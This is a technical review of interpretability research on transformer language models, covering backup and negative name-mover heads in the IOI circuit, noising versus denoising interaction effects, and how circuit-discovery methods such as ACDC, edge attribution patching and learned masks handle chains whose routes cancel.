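They offer a plausible reason why earlier measurements were so noisy. Every replacement value corresponds to some dose, but with ordinary methods the experimenter does not choose that dose. In the example with activations of 6 and 2, setting the core to zero gives a dose of −2, well outside the range where the law holds. Using the average over many statements gives a dose near 0 for a typical pair, but a very large one for a pair whose activations hardly differ. Using the activation from a randomly chosen statement gives a different dose each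 time. They have not yet shown how much of the variation in Rushing and Nanda's results this explains.

### Evidence from the weights

If a slope is a property of the trained network, the network's weights should contain some trace of it. For each later direction, the researchers used only the weights to measure how closely the direction the core writes along matches the directions the later unit reads. A closer match tended to go with a steeper slope. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures ranked the directions identically, was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models.

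The measure computed from the weights has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates about as closely with a direction's overall contribution in the normal model as with the slope, so its correlation with the slope does not show that the weights specifically encode the response to the core. The measure excludes any influence that occurs through changes in where attention heads attend.

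### The part played by normalisation

Ahmad and colleagues also checked whether normalisation could produce these changes. Normalisation multiplies every direct contribution to the logits by the same positive number, so it can make a direct contribution's opposition weaker or stronger but cannot turn it into support. Many counterweights changed from opposing the verdict to supporting it as the dose fell. For one prominent direction in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the researchers calculated that the measured rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change. In half of the comparisons, the rescaling would have moved the contribution the opposite way from the observed change.

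This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%. Deleting a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas changing the dose replaces one activation with another and may even lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to deletions. The small effect they found therefore applies only to three directions and one kind of intervention, and researchers who remove components still need to control for normalisation.

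### Back to the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues had selected the directions for the true-or-false task themselves, so they repeated the experiment on heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified in GPT-2 small. They used the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core, and 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. Ten heads of the IOI circuit are in the last two layers, where the core can influence them.

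| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, the response is curved |
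| L10H6 | Backup name mover | −0.012 | No, the slope may be zero |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | −0.004 | No, the slope may be zero |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. L10H7, which McDougall and colleagues had already identified as suppressing the current prediction, has by far the steepest slope. Five of the other six are backup heads, all with much smaller slopes. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the takeover reported in the original study was the release of an influence already present in the normal model.

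Heads whose query weights more closely matched the name movers' output also tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The key and value weights showed no such relation. This suggests that the name movers influence the later heads mostly by changing where those heads attend, although ten heads are too few to be confident.

The exception, L11H10, probably contains its own boulder pattern. The core can influence it directly or through L10H7. When the researchers moved L10H7 along with the two name movers, instead of letting it respond freely, L11H10's response became almost linear and its slope nearly quadrupled. They infer that L10H7 had been offsetting most of L11H10's response to the core. If so, a researcher who changed only the name movers would see little effect on L11H10, even though it is quite sensitive to them.

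### How often do chains fail?

None of these studies measures how often causal chains fail in a trained model, which would require testing a representative sample of chains. McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda compare direct with total effects. This comparison shows how much the rest of the network compensates for a layer or head, but not what happens along particular chains.

Ahmad and colleagues come closer, since they follow the core's signal through individual later directions. The core supports the correct verdict, so its influence through each of the 52 counterweights has the opposite sign to its total effect. A researcher who judged the core by one of these chains would get the direction of its effect wrong. But 52 out of 81 is not an estimate of how common such chains are, because the researchers chose directions whose most promoted or most suppressed tokens include words for truth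 or falsity. They say that the ratio of counterweights to relays is specific to this selection. Components without such readable vocabulary may behave differently, and so may models writing longer text instead of a one-word verdict.

Swapping the core removed more than half of the total verdict margin in all four models, even when every counterweight could respond to the swap. The counterweights therefore did not come close to cancelling the core's influence.

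## Why does a component's measured effect depend on the rest of the network?

In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues on GPT-2 small, denoising the name mover L9H9 raised the IOI logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head. Noising L9H9 lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, and noising any of eleven other heads had a larger effect. Both figures are averages over the same 1,000 prompt pairs. The two effects differ because denoising measures the head's contribution while the rest of the network processes the corrupted prompt, whereas noising measures it while the rest processes the clean one.

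### Four forward passes

Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide the input to the later layers into the component's own output and the *bypass*, which is everything else in the residual stream at that point. The bypass includes what earlier layers wrote and, for an attention head, the outputs of the other heads in its layer. Each part can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, which gives four forward passes. In all four, the later layers run without any of their activations held fixed.

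In the earlier example with "The manager" and "The managers", the logit difference was 4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Noising one head lowered the clean prompt's logit difference from 4 to 2.5. Suppose that denoising the same head raises the corrupted prompt's logit difference from −2 to −1.

| | Head's output clean | Head's output corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | 4 | 2.5 |
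| Bypass corrupted | −1 | −2 |

The *noising effect* is the drop across the top row, 1.5, and the *denoising effect* is the drop across the bottom row, 1. Both are positive if the head's clean output helps. The *interaction effect* is the first drop minus the second:

interaction = (4 − 2.5) − (−1 − (−2)) = 0.5

The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction, for any component in any network. The gap of 6 between the two prompts is the sum of the denoising effect (1), the effect of changing only the bypass (4.5, from −2 to 2.5), and the interaction (0.5).

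Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). They write Y(a, M(a′)) for the output when the model runs on input a but component M is given the activation it has on input a′. Here *a* is a whole prompt, not the first component of a chain. The word "pure" is a little misleading because the denoising effect, although it excludes the interaction, is still the head's effect in one particular context, the corrupted prompt.

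The interaction term comes from epidemiology. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same formula and credits it to a decomposition by Tyler VanderWeele. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) note that statisticians often treat this term as a nuisance, but argue that it can carry clinical information. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the same view of the interaction in neural networks, and recommend measuring it rather than trying to remove it.

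### When is the interaction small?

The four passes give the later layers four residual vectors, which form the corners of a parallelogram. One side is the component's change and the other is the bypass's change. The interaction is zero if the component's change has the same effect on the output whether the bypass is clean or corrupted. This is always true if the later layers are *affine* (a linear function plus a constant), because an affine function has the same slope everywhere. If the later layers are curved, the slope along the component's side can differ between the clean and corrupted bypass.

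Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much it can differ:

|interaction| ≤ size of component's change × size of bypass's change × greatest curvature

Curvature here is the largest absolute second derivative in any direction at a point, and the limit uses its greatest value on the parallelogram. The limit holds because the interaction equals the average, over the parallelogram, of the rate at which the slope along one side changes as one moves along the other, and that rate never exceeds the product on the right.

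A small example shows why the two methods agree when the prompts are similar. Let the output be 2m + 3b + mb, where m is the component's output and b is the bypass. Raising both from 0 to 1 gives a denoising effect of 2, a noising effect of 3 and an interaction of 1. Raising them only to 0.5 gives a denoising effect of 1, a noising effect of 1.25 and an interaction of 0.25. Halving both changes halves the denoising effect but quarters the interaction, which falls from a third of the noising effect to a fifth.

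The formula gives only a maximum for the interaction. The interaction can be zero even in a curved network, for example if the output is the sum of one function of the component and another of the bypass. But when the researchers moved each of six heads in the IOI circuit step by step towards its corrupted activation, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the head's change. It was negative for L9H9 and positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6.

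Vaidyanathan and colleagues found very little interaction in compiled Tracr models, which they attribute to these models being piecewise affine (made of flat pieces joined at kinks). But this guarantees zero interaction only if the whole parallelogram lies on one flat piece. For example, the function max(0, m + b − 1) is piecewise affine, yet its interaction is 1 because it equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 at the other three corners. The low interaction in compiled models therefore also depends on the programs and inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that a benchmark built from such models can make a method look more reliable than it would be on a trained network.

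### Two rankings of the same heads

To see how much the choice of method matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by its noising effect and again by its denoising effect. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which matched the original circuit studies. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two methods put the heads in the same order.

| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
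|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural | 0.989 |
| IOI | The names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A different profession | 0.826 |
| Greater-Than (completing a later year) | Last two digits of the first year become 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI | All names replaced, so that none repeats | 0.509 |

The researchers attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts. The two IOI results are the best evidence for this because they differ only in the corrupted prompt, while the other rows differ in task and sometimes in model. Greater-Than shows that similar wording is not enough, since its prompts differ only in two digits. The upper limit applies to the distance between activations, which a researcher cannot judge by counting changed words.

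The next table shows some of the IOI heads when the corrupted prompt replaces all the names.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
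| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |

L9H6 is the second most helpful head in the model when measured by denoising, but the third most harmful when measured by noising. A researcher who used only noising and kept the heads with the largest positive effects would leave out one of the heads that write the answer.

Denoising misses heads at the start of the chain. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect that a name has appeared before, and the S-inhibition heads use that information to steer the name movers. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high, L5H5 at 19. The early heads behave like inputs to an AND gate. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring one head's output does little while the heads that work with it still carry corrupted signals.

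Noising can also miss the early heads, depending on the choice of corrupted prompt. If the researchers only swap the two names, all four induction heads fall outside the noising top 26, but one of them, L5H5, ranks second when all the names change. The measured effects are also averages over prompt pairs, and they vary a lot from pair to pair. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its mean.

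Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe the negative interaction of the name movers as *backup compensation*, because a name mover contributes less when the rest of the circuit is working. The negative name movers may account for part of this interaction. Noising L8H6 halves the harm that each of them does, which suggests that they oppose the answer less when the S-inhibition heads carry no signal about a repeated name. They would then counteract L9H9's signal less on the corrupted prompt. But compensation does not always produce an interaction. If a later component always removes 70% of an earlier one's signal, both noising and denoising measure the remaining 30%, and the interaction is zero.

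### Changing several components at once

Circuit studies usually remove whole sets of components, and the separate effects do not simply add up. For two components, Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the joint noising effect as

joint effect = effect of first + effect of second + cross-interaction

The *cross-interaction* between two components is how much either one's effect changes when the other is removed. In the Greater-Than task, removing the second MLP layer (MLP1, counting from zero) lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and removing the third (MLP2) lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the cross-interaction is 0.216. The general theorem adds one such term for every subset of two or more components. Three components have four cross-interactions, and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million.

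These terms can be large enough that removing more heads does less damage. Removing the 26 circuit heads lowers the IOI logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68, and it did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed.

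A cross-interaction can occur without curvature, unlike the interaction of a single component with its bypass. In the linear example with B = 2A and C = 3B − 5A, let A be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted one. Noising A lowers C by 1, noising B lowers it by 6, and noising both lowers it by 1. The cross-interaction is 1 − 1 − 6 = −6, the negative of A's effect through B. Fixing B blocks that path, so A is left with only its direct effect of −5.

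In trained networks, all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine early heads have a negative cross-interaction, as expected if the early heads act partly through the S-inhibition heads. The strongest is −0.503, between L5H5 and L8H6. It reduces L5H5's effect from about 1.08 to 0.58, so L5H5 must also act through other routes.

A positive cross-interaction is harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the positive value for MLP1 and MLP2 to mean that the two layers overlap in function. But the value would also be positive if a path from MLP1 through MLP2 opposed MLP1's overall effect, as the linear example implies when the path's weight changes sign.

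The backup heads in the IOI circuit show that a head's own interaction reveals little about which heads it interacts with. Wang and colleagues had found that four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers, and all four have a negative interaction. If this meant that they were backing up the name movers, their effects should grow when the three name movers are removed. The effects of L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 each change by less than 0.02, and that of L10H6 rises by about 0.10. The largest changes are in two heads that do not behave like name movers. L10H2's effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 goes from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). These two heads also responded most strongly of all the backup heads in the dose experiments of Ahmad and colleagues, which makes the result more convincing.

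The backup heads clearly matter as a group. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name movers lowered the IOI logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. These results are compatible with three of the backup heads gaining almost nothing, since a few others could account for most of the group's response. The two studies also remove heads in different ways, so their figures are not directly comparable.

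Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each component separately in the intact model can fail to identify a backup. Take a model whose output is max(A, B), with A = 5 and its backup B = 3, and a third component, N, that also equals 3 but never affects the output. Changing B or N slightly, or removing either, leaves the output at 5, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish B from N. If A is removed first, however, removing B lowers the output from 3 to 0, while removing N still has no effect.

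One remedy is to measure every candidate twice, once with the main components present and once without, and rank the candidates by how much their effects grow. The change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, so the researcher does not need to calculate millions of terms. On the IOI task, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the researcher must already know which components to remove. In a broader test covering four kinds of mechanism, the ranking's average correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

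Even the interaction between two heads may depend on which other heads are present. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) tested all 1,024 combinations in which each of ten IOI heads was either kept or replaced by its average. L9H6's contribution ranged from −1.21 to 0.19, depending on the other nine. Pairs of name movers reinforced each other in some combinations (average peak strength 0.27) and duplicated each other in others (0.17), so a single signed score per pair couldn't represent both effects. Pairs of an induction head and an S-inhibition head were more consistent, with an average peak reinforcement of 0.38 and almost no duplication.

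### Interaction and broken chains

A chain can be misleading even when the interaction is small, as the linear example shows. When A is the input that changes, the four-pass decomposition for B gives noising and denoising effects of 6 on C, so the interaction is zero and the link from B to C has the same strength in both contexts. But the direct path from A to C reduces A's total effect on C to 1, and a direct weight of −6 would reduce it to zero without creating any interaction.

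A chain can hold even when the interaction is large. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect on the disease alone. If A is the drug, B is the activated protein and C is the effect on the disease, then B = A and C = A × B, and the drug's whole effect comes from the interaction. The table compares this case with the linear example and with the boulder example, where A is the boulder, B is ducking and C is survival.

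| Example | Noising effect of B | Denoising effect of B | Interaction | Effect of A that bypasses B | Total effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | 6 | 6 | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| Boulder | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Drug | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The boulder and drug examples give identical results for B, but A affects the final outcome in only one of them. Measuring B alone cannot distinguish the two cases because they differ in how A acts through its other route.

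The interaction shows whether a link keeps its strength when its surroundings change. A researcher who tested the hiker's ducking only by noising would find a strong link to survival. Denoising would show that the link depends on the boulder.

Even when noising and denoising agree, they give limited evidence about a longer chain inside a network, because they measure B with the rest of the network running on either the clean prompt or the corrupted one. Patching an early component A creates a third context, in which everything downstream of A has changed and everything else has not. For example, L10H7 lowers the IOI logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 after the name movers are removed. Using the intact-model figure for the second link in the chain from the name movers through L10H7 to the output would therefore give the wrong sign for L10H7's effect once the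 name movers are gone.

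## What do circuit-finding methods do with a chain whose end-to-end effect is small?

A circuit-finding method scores parts of a network and keeps those that score highly enough. Whether it keeps a chain with strong links and a small end-to-end effect depends mostly on what it scores. The earlier linear example contains such a chain:

- B = 2A
- C = 3B − 5A

As before, A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. C, the output measure, is 1 on the clean prompt because the route through B adds 6 and the direct edge subtracts 5.

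The table shows what four kinds of method keep at a threshold of 2. A score is positive if replacing the clean signal with the corrupted one lowers the measured value, and the methods compare the score's absolute value with the threshold.

| What the method scores | Scores | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Each node, by its effect on C | A: 1, B: 6 | B |
| Each edge, by its effect on C | A→B: 6, B→C: 6, A→C: −5 | All three edges |
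| A whole set of edges, by how well it reproduces C and how small it is | The empty set misses by 1 | Possibly nothing |
| Each edge, by its effect on the next node | A→B: 2, B→C: 6, A→C: −5 | All three edges |

### Nodes and their effect on the output

Kramár and colleagues define a node's contribution as the size of its average noising effect. In the example, B scores 6 and A scores only 1, so the circuit includes B but omits A, and nothing in it explains where B's value came from. Mueller points to a real circuit with this gap, in which a feature that continues numbered lists has no incoming edges.

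By this definition, leaving out A is not a mistake, because changing A has little total effect. Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check for important nodes their fast method may have missed. The check patches random subsets of the low-ranked nodes and puts an upper limit on the effect any one of them is likely to have. That limit applies to total effects, so the check gives no grounds for flagging A.

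Patching random subsets can itself give a misleading score. The method compares subsets that include a node with subsets that do not. Corrupting A lowers C by 1 while B is intact, but raises it by 5 once B is corrupted. If each node enters a subset with probability p, A's expected score is therefore

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

This is 0 when p is one sixth and −2 when p is one half. The second value is large enough in magnitude to reach the threshold, but it has the wrong sign. Kramár and colleagues state that the estimate is unbiased only if nodes do not interact, and that the bias grows in proportion to p under a simple model of interaction.

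Effects can also cancel across prompts. Suppose a feature raises the output measure by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the rest. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) averages effects over prompts before taking the absolute value, which would give this feature a score of 0. The fast estimate of Kramár and colleagues takes the absolute value for each prompt pair before averaging, which would give the feature a score of 3.

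### When the score is only an estimate

Patching every node separately often takes too much compute. Kramár and colleagues calculate that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate every node's effect at once, but its estimates are less reliable when effects along different routes offset each other.

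Suppose a nonlinearity makes the gradient estimate A's effect through B as 5 instead of 6. This error of one sixth on one route reduces the estimated total effect to 5 − 5 = 0, although the true total is 6 − 5 = 1.

Kramár and colleagues address this with *GradDrop*, which repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of the results and divides by one less than the number of layers. In the example, zeroing B's layer removes the route through B and leaves −5. If the model has 12 layers and neither route passes through the other ten, zeroing any of those ten or A's own layer gives 0, so A scores 5/11, or about 0.45.

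This is still below the true effect, but A is no longer at the bottom of the ranking. Kramár and colleagues then run actual patching on the nodes, starting from the top of the ranking, which would give A its correct score of 1. GradDrop can thus recover a small effect that the gradient estimate missed, but it doesn't make the effect larger, so A still falls below a threshold of 2.

### Edges and their effect on the output

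The procedure of Conmy and colleagues, called *ACDC* (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), tests edges instead of nodes. It works as follows:

1. Start with the full graph and visit the nodes in order from output to input.
2. At each node, replace the signal on one incoming edge with the corrupted signal.
3. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's output. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions.
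4. If the distance grows by less than τ, cut the edge permanently. Then test the next edge in the graph that remains.

In the example, we can use the distance between C and its true value of 1 as the metric. Cutting B→C changes C to −5, a distance of 6. Cutting A→C changes C to 6, a distance of 5. Cutting A→B sets B to 0 and C to −5, a distance of 6. All three distances exceed τ = 2, so ACDC keeps all three edges.

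This result assumes that the graph begins at A. If A is an attention head that reads from the prompt, the graph has a fourth edge, from the prompt to A. Cutting that edge sets A, B and C to 0, a distance of only 1, so ACDC cuts it. The circuit then has three strong edges that never carry the clean signal.

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) prune their circuits by deleting nodes with no incoming or no outgoing edges until no such nodes remain. Here that would delete A, then B, and then the whole circuit. The edges pass their tests because each test disturbs one route, but cutting A off from the prompt disturbs both.

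Earlier cuts also affect later tests. If τ is 5.5, ACDC keeps B→C and cuts A→C, which leaves C at 6. Cutting A→B next brings C down to 0, which is closer to the true value, so ACDC cuts that edge too and keeps only B→C. A method that scored every edge in the intact network would keep both edges of the chain. Conmy and colleagues report one experiment in which the order of a node's parents changed what ACDC found.

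The distance measure also affects which edges ACDC keeps. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on task scores such as the logit difference, where the aim is to avoid lowering the score. Suppose ACDC cuts an edge unless doing so lowers C by at least 2. It keeps B→C, then cuts A→C because this raises C to 6. It keeps A→B and the edge from the prompt to A, since cutting either would now lower C from 6 to 0. The resulting circuit is a chain from the prompt through A and B to C that outputs 6, while the full model outputs 1.

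Similarly, on the IOI task, ACDC failed to recover the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference. With the KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

### Edge attribution patching

Testing every edge in GPT-2 small requires a separate run for each. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) scores them all using two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge from u to v is

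(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, L is the task measure with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. For A→B, the first factor is 0 − 1 = −1. Adding 1 to what B receives raises C by 6, so the second factor is −6 and the score is 6. The other two edges score 6 and −5.

The score for A→B is 6, although A changes B by only 2, because the score includes B's later effect on C. It measures the effect of the path from A through B when the direct edge from A to C is held at its clean value. The scores of the two edges leaving A add up to 6 − 5 = 1, which is A's total effect. Gradient scores add up the same way in nonlinear networks, because the gradient at a node's output is the sum of the gradients at the inputs that receive it. An EAP graph can therefore show that a node's effects along different paths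 offset each other, if it keeps the signs and includes all of the node's outgoing edges.

Adding up absolute scores would give 11 for A, nearly twice B's score of 6. Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score because selecting the highest signed scores would discard components with important negative effects, even though the resulting circuit would perform the task better. In the example, selecting by signed score would discard A→C and give an output of 6. That circuit would score 6 on their faithfulness scale, where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the full model.

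Hanna and colleagues also improved EAP for cases where the gradient on the clean prompt is zero. Suppose C = min(B, 1), and B falls from 2 to 0 when the prompt is corrupted. C falls from 1 to 0, but EAP gives B→C a score of 0 because C is flat at B = 2. Their method, *EAP-IG*, averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. If five blends put B at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the others. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.4 by B's drop of 2 gives a score of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

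On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. In the linear example, EAP-IG gives the same scores as EAP because the gradient is the same for every blend.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that EAP identified circuits better than ACDC, and they recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains. Such comparisons usually measure overlap with circuits researchers found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that circuits with similar overlap can differ in faithfulness. The hand-made circuits also came largely from patching experiments that measured effects on the output, so agreement with them is weak evidence of whether a method handles offsetting routes well.

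### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues score nodes first, then edges. Their nodes are features learned by sparse autoencoders, plus error terms for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They use gradients to estimate each node's effect on the output, keep the nodes that score above one threshold, and then apply a second threshold to the edges.

To weigh an edge from u to d, the sparse feature circuit method corrupts u, holds every node between the two at its clean value, and finds the resulting value of d. The edge's weight is the change in the *output* when d takes this value. The weights in the example are therefore 6, 6 and −5, the same as for EAP. But if the node threshold is 2, the method has already removed A and both of its edges, so it keeps only B and its edge to C, while EAP keeps all three edges.

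Marks and colleagues tested these circuits on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. About 100 nodes in the first model and 500 in the second accounted for most of the performance, whereas explaining half of it with neurons took around 1,500 and 50,000. (The comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because a single error term can carry a lot of information.)

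However, the faithfulness test left out the first third of each circuit. Early nodes often respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. A high score therefore does not show that the circuit has the right early nodes, where a chain like A→B begins. Marks and colleagues also raised the threshold for the circuits they interpreted in detail, to keep the number of nodes manageable. These circuits had 86 and 223 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

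### Chosen paths

In path patching, the researcher chooses the path, so the method does not search for edges. Wang and colleagues first run the original prompt with one head, the *sender*, corrupted and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. They record what a later *receiver* would compute. Then they rerun the original prompt with only the receiver changed to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

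When A is the sender and B is the receiver, the recorded value of B is 0, and C falls by 6 in the second run. When C is the receiver, B stays frozen at 2, and C rises by 5.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They copy parts of the graph until every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The paths that the researcher considers important receive the clean prompt, and the others receive the corrupted one. In the example, this turns the network into

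C = 6x₁ − 5x₂

where x₁ is the input to the path through B and x₂ is the input to the direct path. The *proportion explained* is 1 minus the error in the output divided by the total effect of corrupting the prompt, which is 1 here.

| Paths considered important | C | Error | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Only the path through B | 6 | 5 | −400% |
| Only the direct path | −5 | 6 | −500% |
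| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0% |

By this measure, an explanation that includes only one of the two routes is much worse than one that includes neither. The measure is also relative to the total effect, so the penalty for omitting a route grows as the routes come closer to cancelling.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ignore the sign of the error on each example before averaging. They also describe a variant that averages first, which can remove the effect of heuristics unrelated to the behaviour under study, such as a preference for common words. But this variant can also make a poor explanation look good if its errors on different examples have opposite signs.

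### A mask over the whole network

Unlike the methods above, which measure one node, edge or set of paths at a time, mask-learning methods adjust all the parts together. In *subnetwork probing*, which Conmy and colleagues adapted for finding circuits, each component has a mask value between 0 and 1 that blends its corrupted and clean activations. The masks are trained to reproduce the model's output while keeping few components, with a parameter λ setting the penalty for each component kept. Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 then gives the circuit. Other methods put the masks on edges.

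We can see what an edge mask would prefer by adding λ for each of the three edges to the distance between C and its true value:

| Edges kept | C | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 3λ |
| A→B and B→C | 6 | 5 + 2λ |
| A→C | −5 | 6 + λ |
| None | 0 | 1 |

The best mask keeps everything when λ is below 1/3 and nothing when λ is above it. No value of λ makes the chain through B alone the best choice. If the two routes offset each other exactly, the empty mask would have zero loss and be the best choice for any positive λ.

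The empty circuit is reasonable if the goal is to reproduce the output with as few parts as possible. But it describes the network's computation poorly, because it leaves out two routes whose effects are each at least five times as large as the difference between them.

Fractional mask values could make the result harder to predict. If both edges of the chain have a mask of about 0.41 and the direct edge has a mask of 0, then C = 6 × 0.41² ≈ 1, which matches the full model. Rounding these masks to 0 or 1 would then remove every edge from the circuit and change C to 0.

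### Edges and their effect on the next node

The remaining option is to score each edge only by how much it changes the node it enters. A→B scores 2, just enough to keep it, and the other two edges score 6 and −5. This method keeps the chain however small its end-to-end effect is, so you can't tell from the scores whether the chain matters for the output. Mueller discusses this approach in general terms and warns that it would keep many more nodes than an explanation needs. In his example, he used the method of Marks and colleagues with an internal feature's activation in place of the output.

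Whether an edge passes a threshold on local effects also depends on the units of each node. Suppose we rescale B so that B = 20A and C = 0.3B − 5A. A has the same effect on C as before, but the score for A→B rises from 2 to 20. Rescaling does not change edge scores based on the output, so A→B would still score 6.

If B is a vector, local scores also count changes to B that no later component uses. In the earlier example, A writes to B's first coordinate and C reads only the second. A changes B, so a method that uses local scores keeps A→B. EAP gives the edge a score of 0 because it multiplies A's change, which lies along the first coordinate, by a gradient that lies along the second. ACDC would remove the edge because cutting it leaves C unchanged.

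Output-based edge scores test A→B by measuring how the change that A actually makes in B affects the output. They can therefore eliminate a chain that fails because the contrasts do not match, as in the dog-bite example. They do not eliminate a chain that fails because another route offsets it, since the test leaves that other route unchanged.

### Combining interventions and modelling interactions

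Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare searches such as ACDC, gradient methods such as EAP, and learned masks. They classify the edges that enter a node as AND, OR or ADDER, depending on how the edges combine. ADDER edges each contribute separately. Noising tends to miss OR edges, and denoising tends to miss AND edges. Chen and colleagues argue that searches and masks still recover some of these edges, whereas gradient methods recover none. All three kinds of method recover ADDER edges with either noising or denoising.

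Chen and colleagues propose finding one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit are AND edges, those only in the denoising circuit are OR edges, and those in both are ADDER edges. This helps with backup components, but it does not separate the two routes in the linear example. Both interventions give scores of 6, 6 and −5, so at a threshold of 2 all three edges count as ADDER edges. But C does not fit their definition of an ADDER node, which has its greatest effect when all its inputs are present, because removing A→C raises C from 1 to 6. Their scheme has no category for inputs that oppose each other.

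Chen and colleagues also describe non-transitivity as a pitfall caused by incomplete circuits. A complete circuit would show both routes and help a reader notice that their effects offset each other, but the chain from A through B to C would still be non-transitive.

Tan and colleagues look for circuits with a graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between nodes. They argue that separate edge scores can be insufficient because two edges into the same component may interact. For small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ arriving along those edges, the interaction is approximately

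Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Q describes the curvature of the output measure at that component's input. In the linear example Q is 0. Corrupting both edges into C lowers it by 1, exactly the sum of their separate scores, 6 and −5. Separate scores with their signs therefore contain everything needed to predict this offset, and the problem arises only when a method discards the signs or omits an edge.

Tan and colleagues trained their network on models with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. They scored how reliably it ranked an edge inside the circuit above one outside it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The median score was 0.946, and it fell to 0.926 when they stopped the network from passing information between connected edges. Using those connections seems to help a little, but this comparison does not show that it helps by capturing interactions.

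The test models follow known programs, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such models. High scores on them do not settle which edges to keep when ordinary training produces two routes with large individual effects but a small combined effect.

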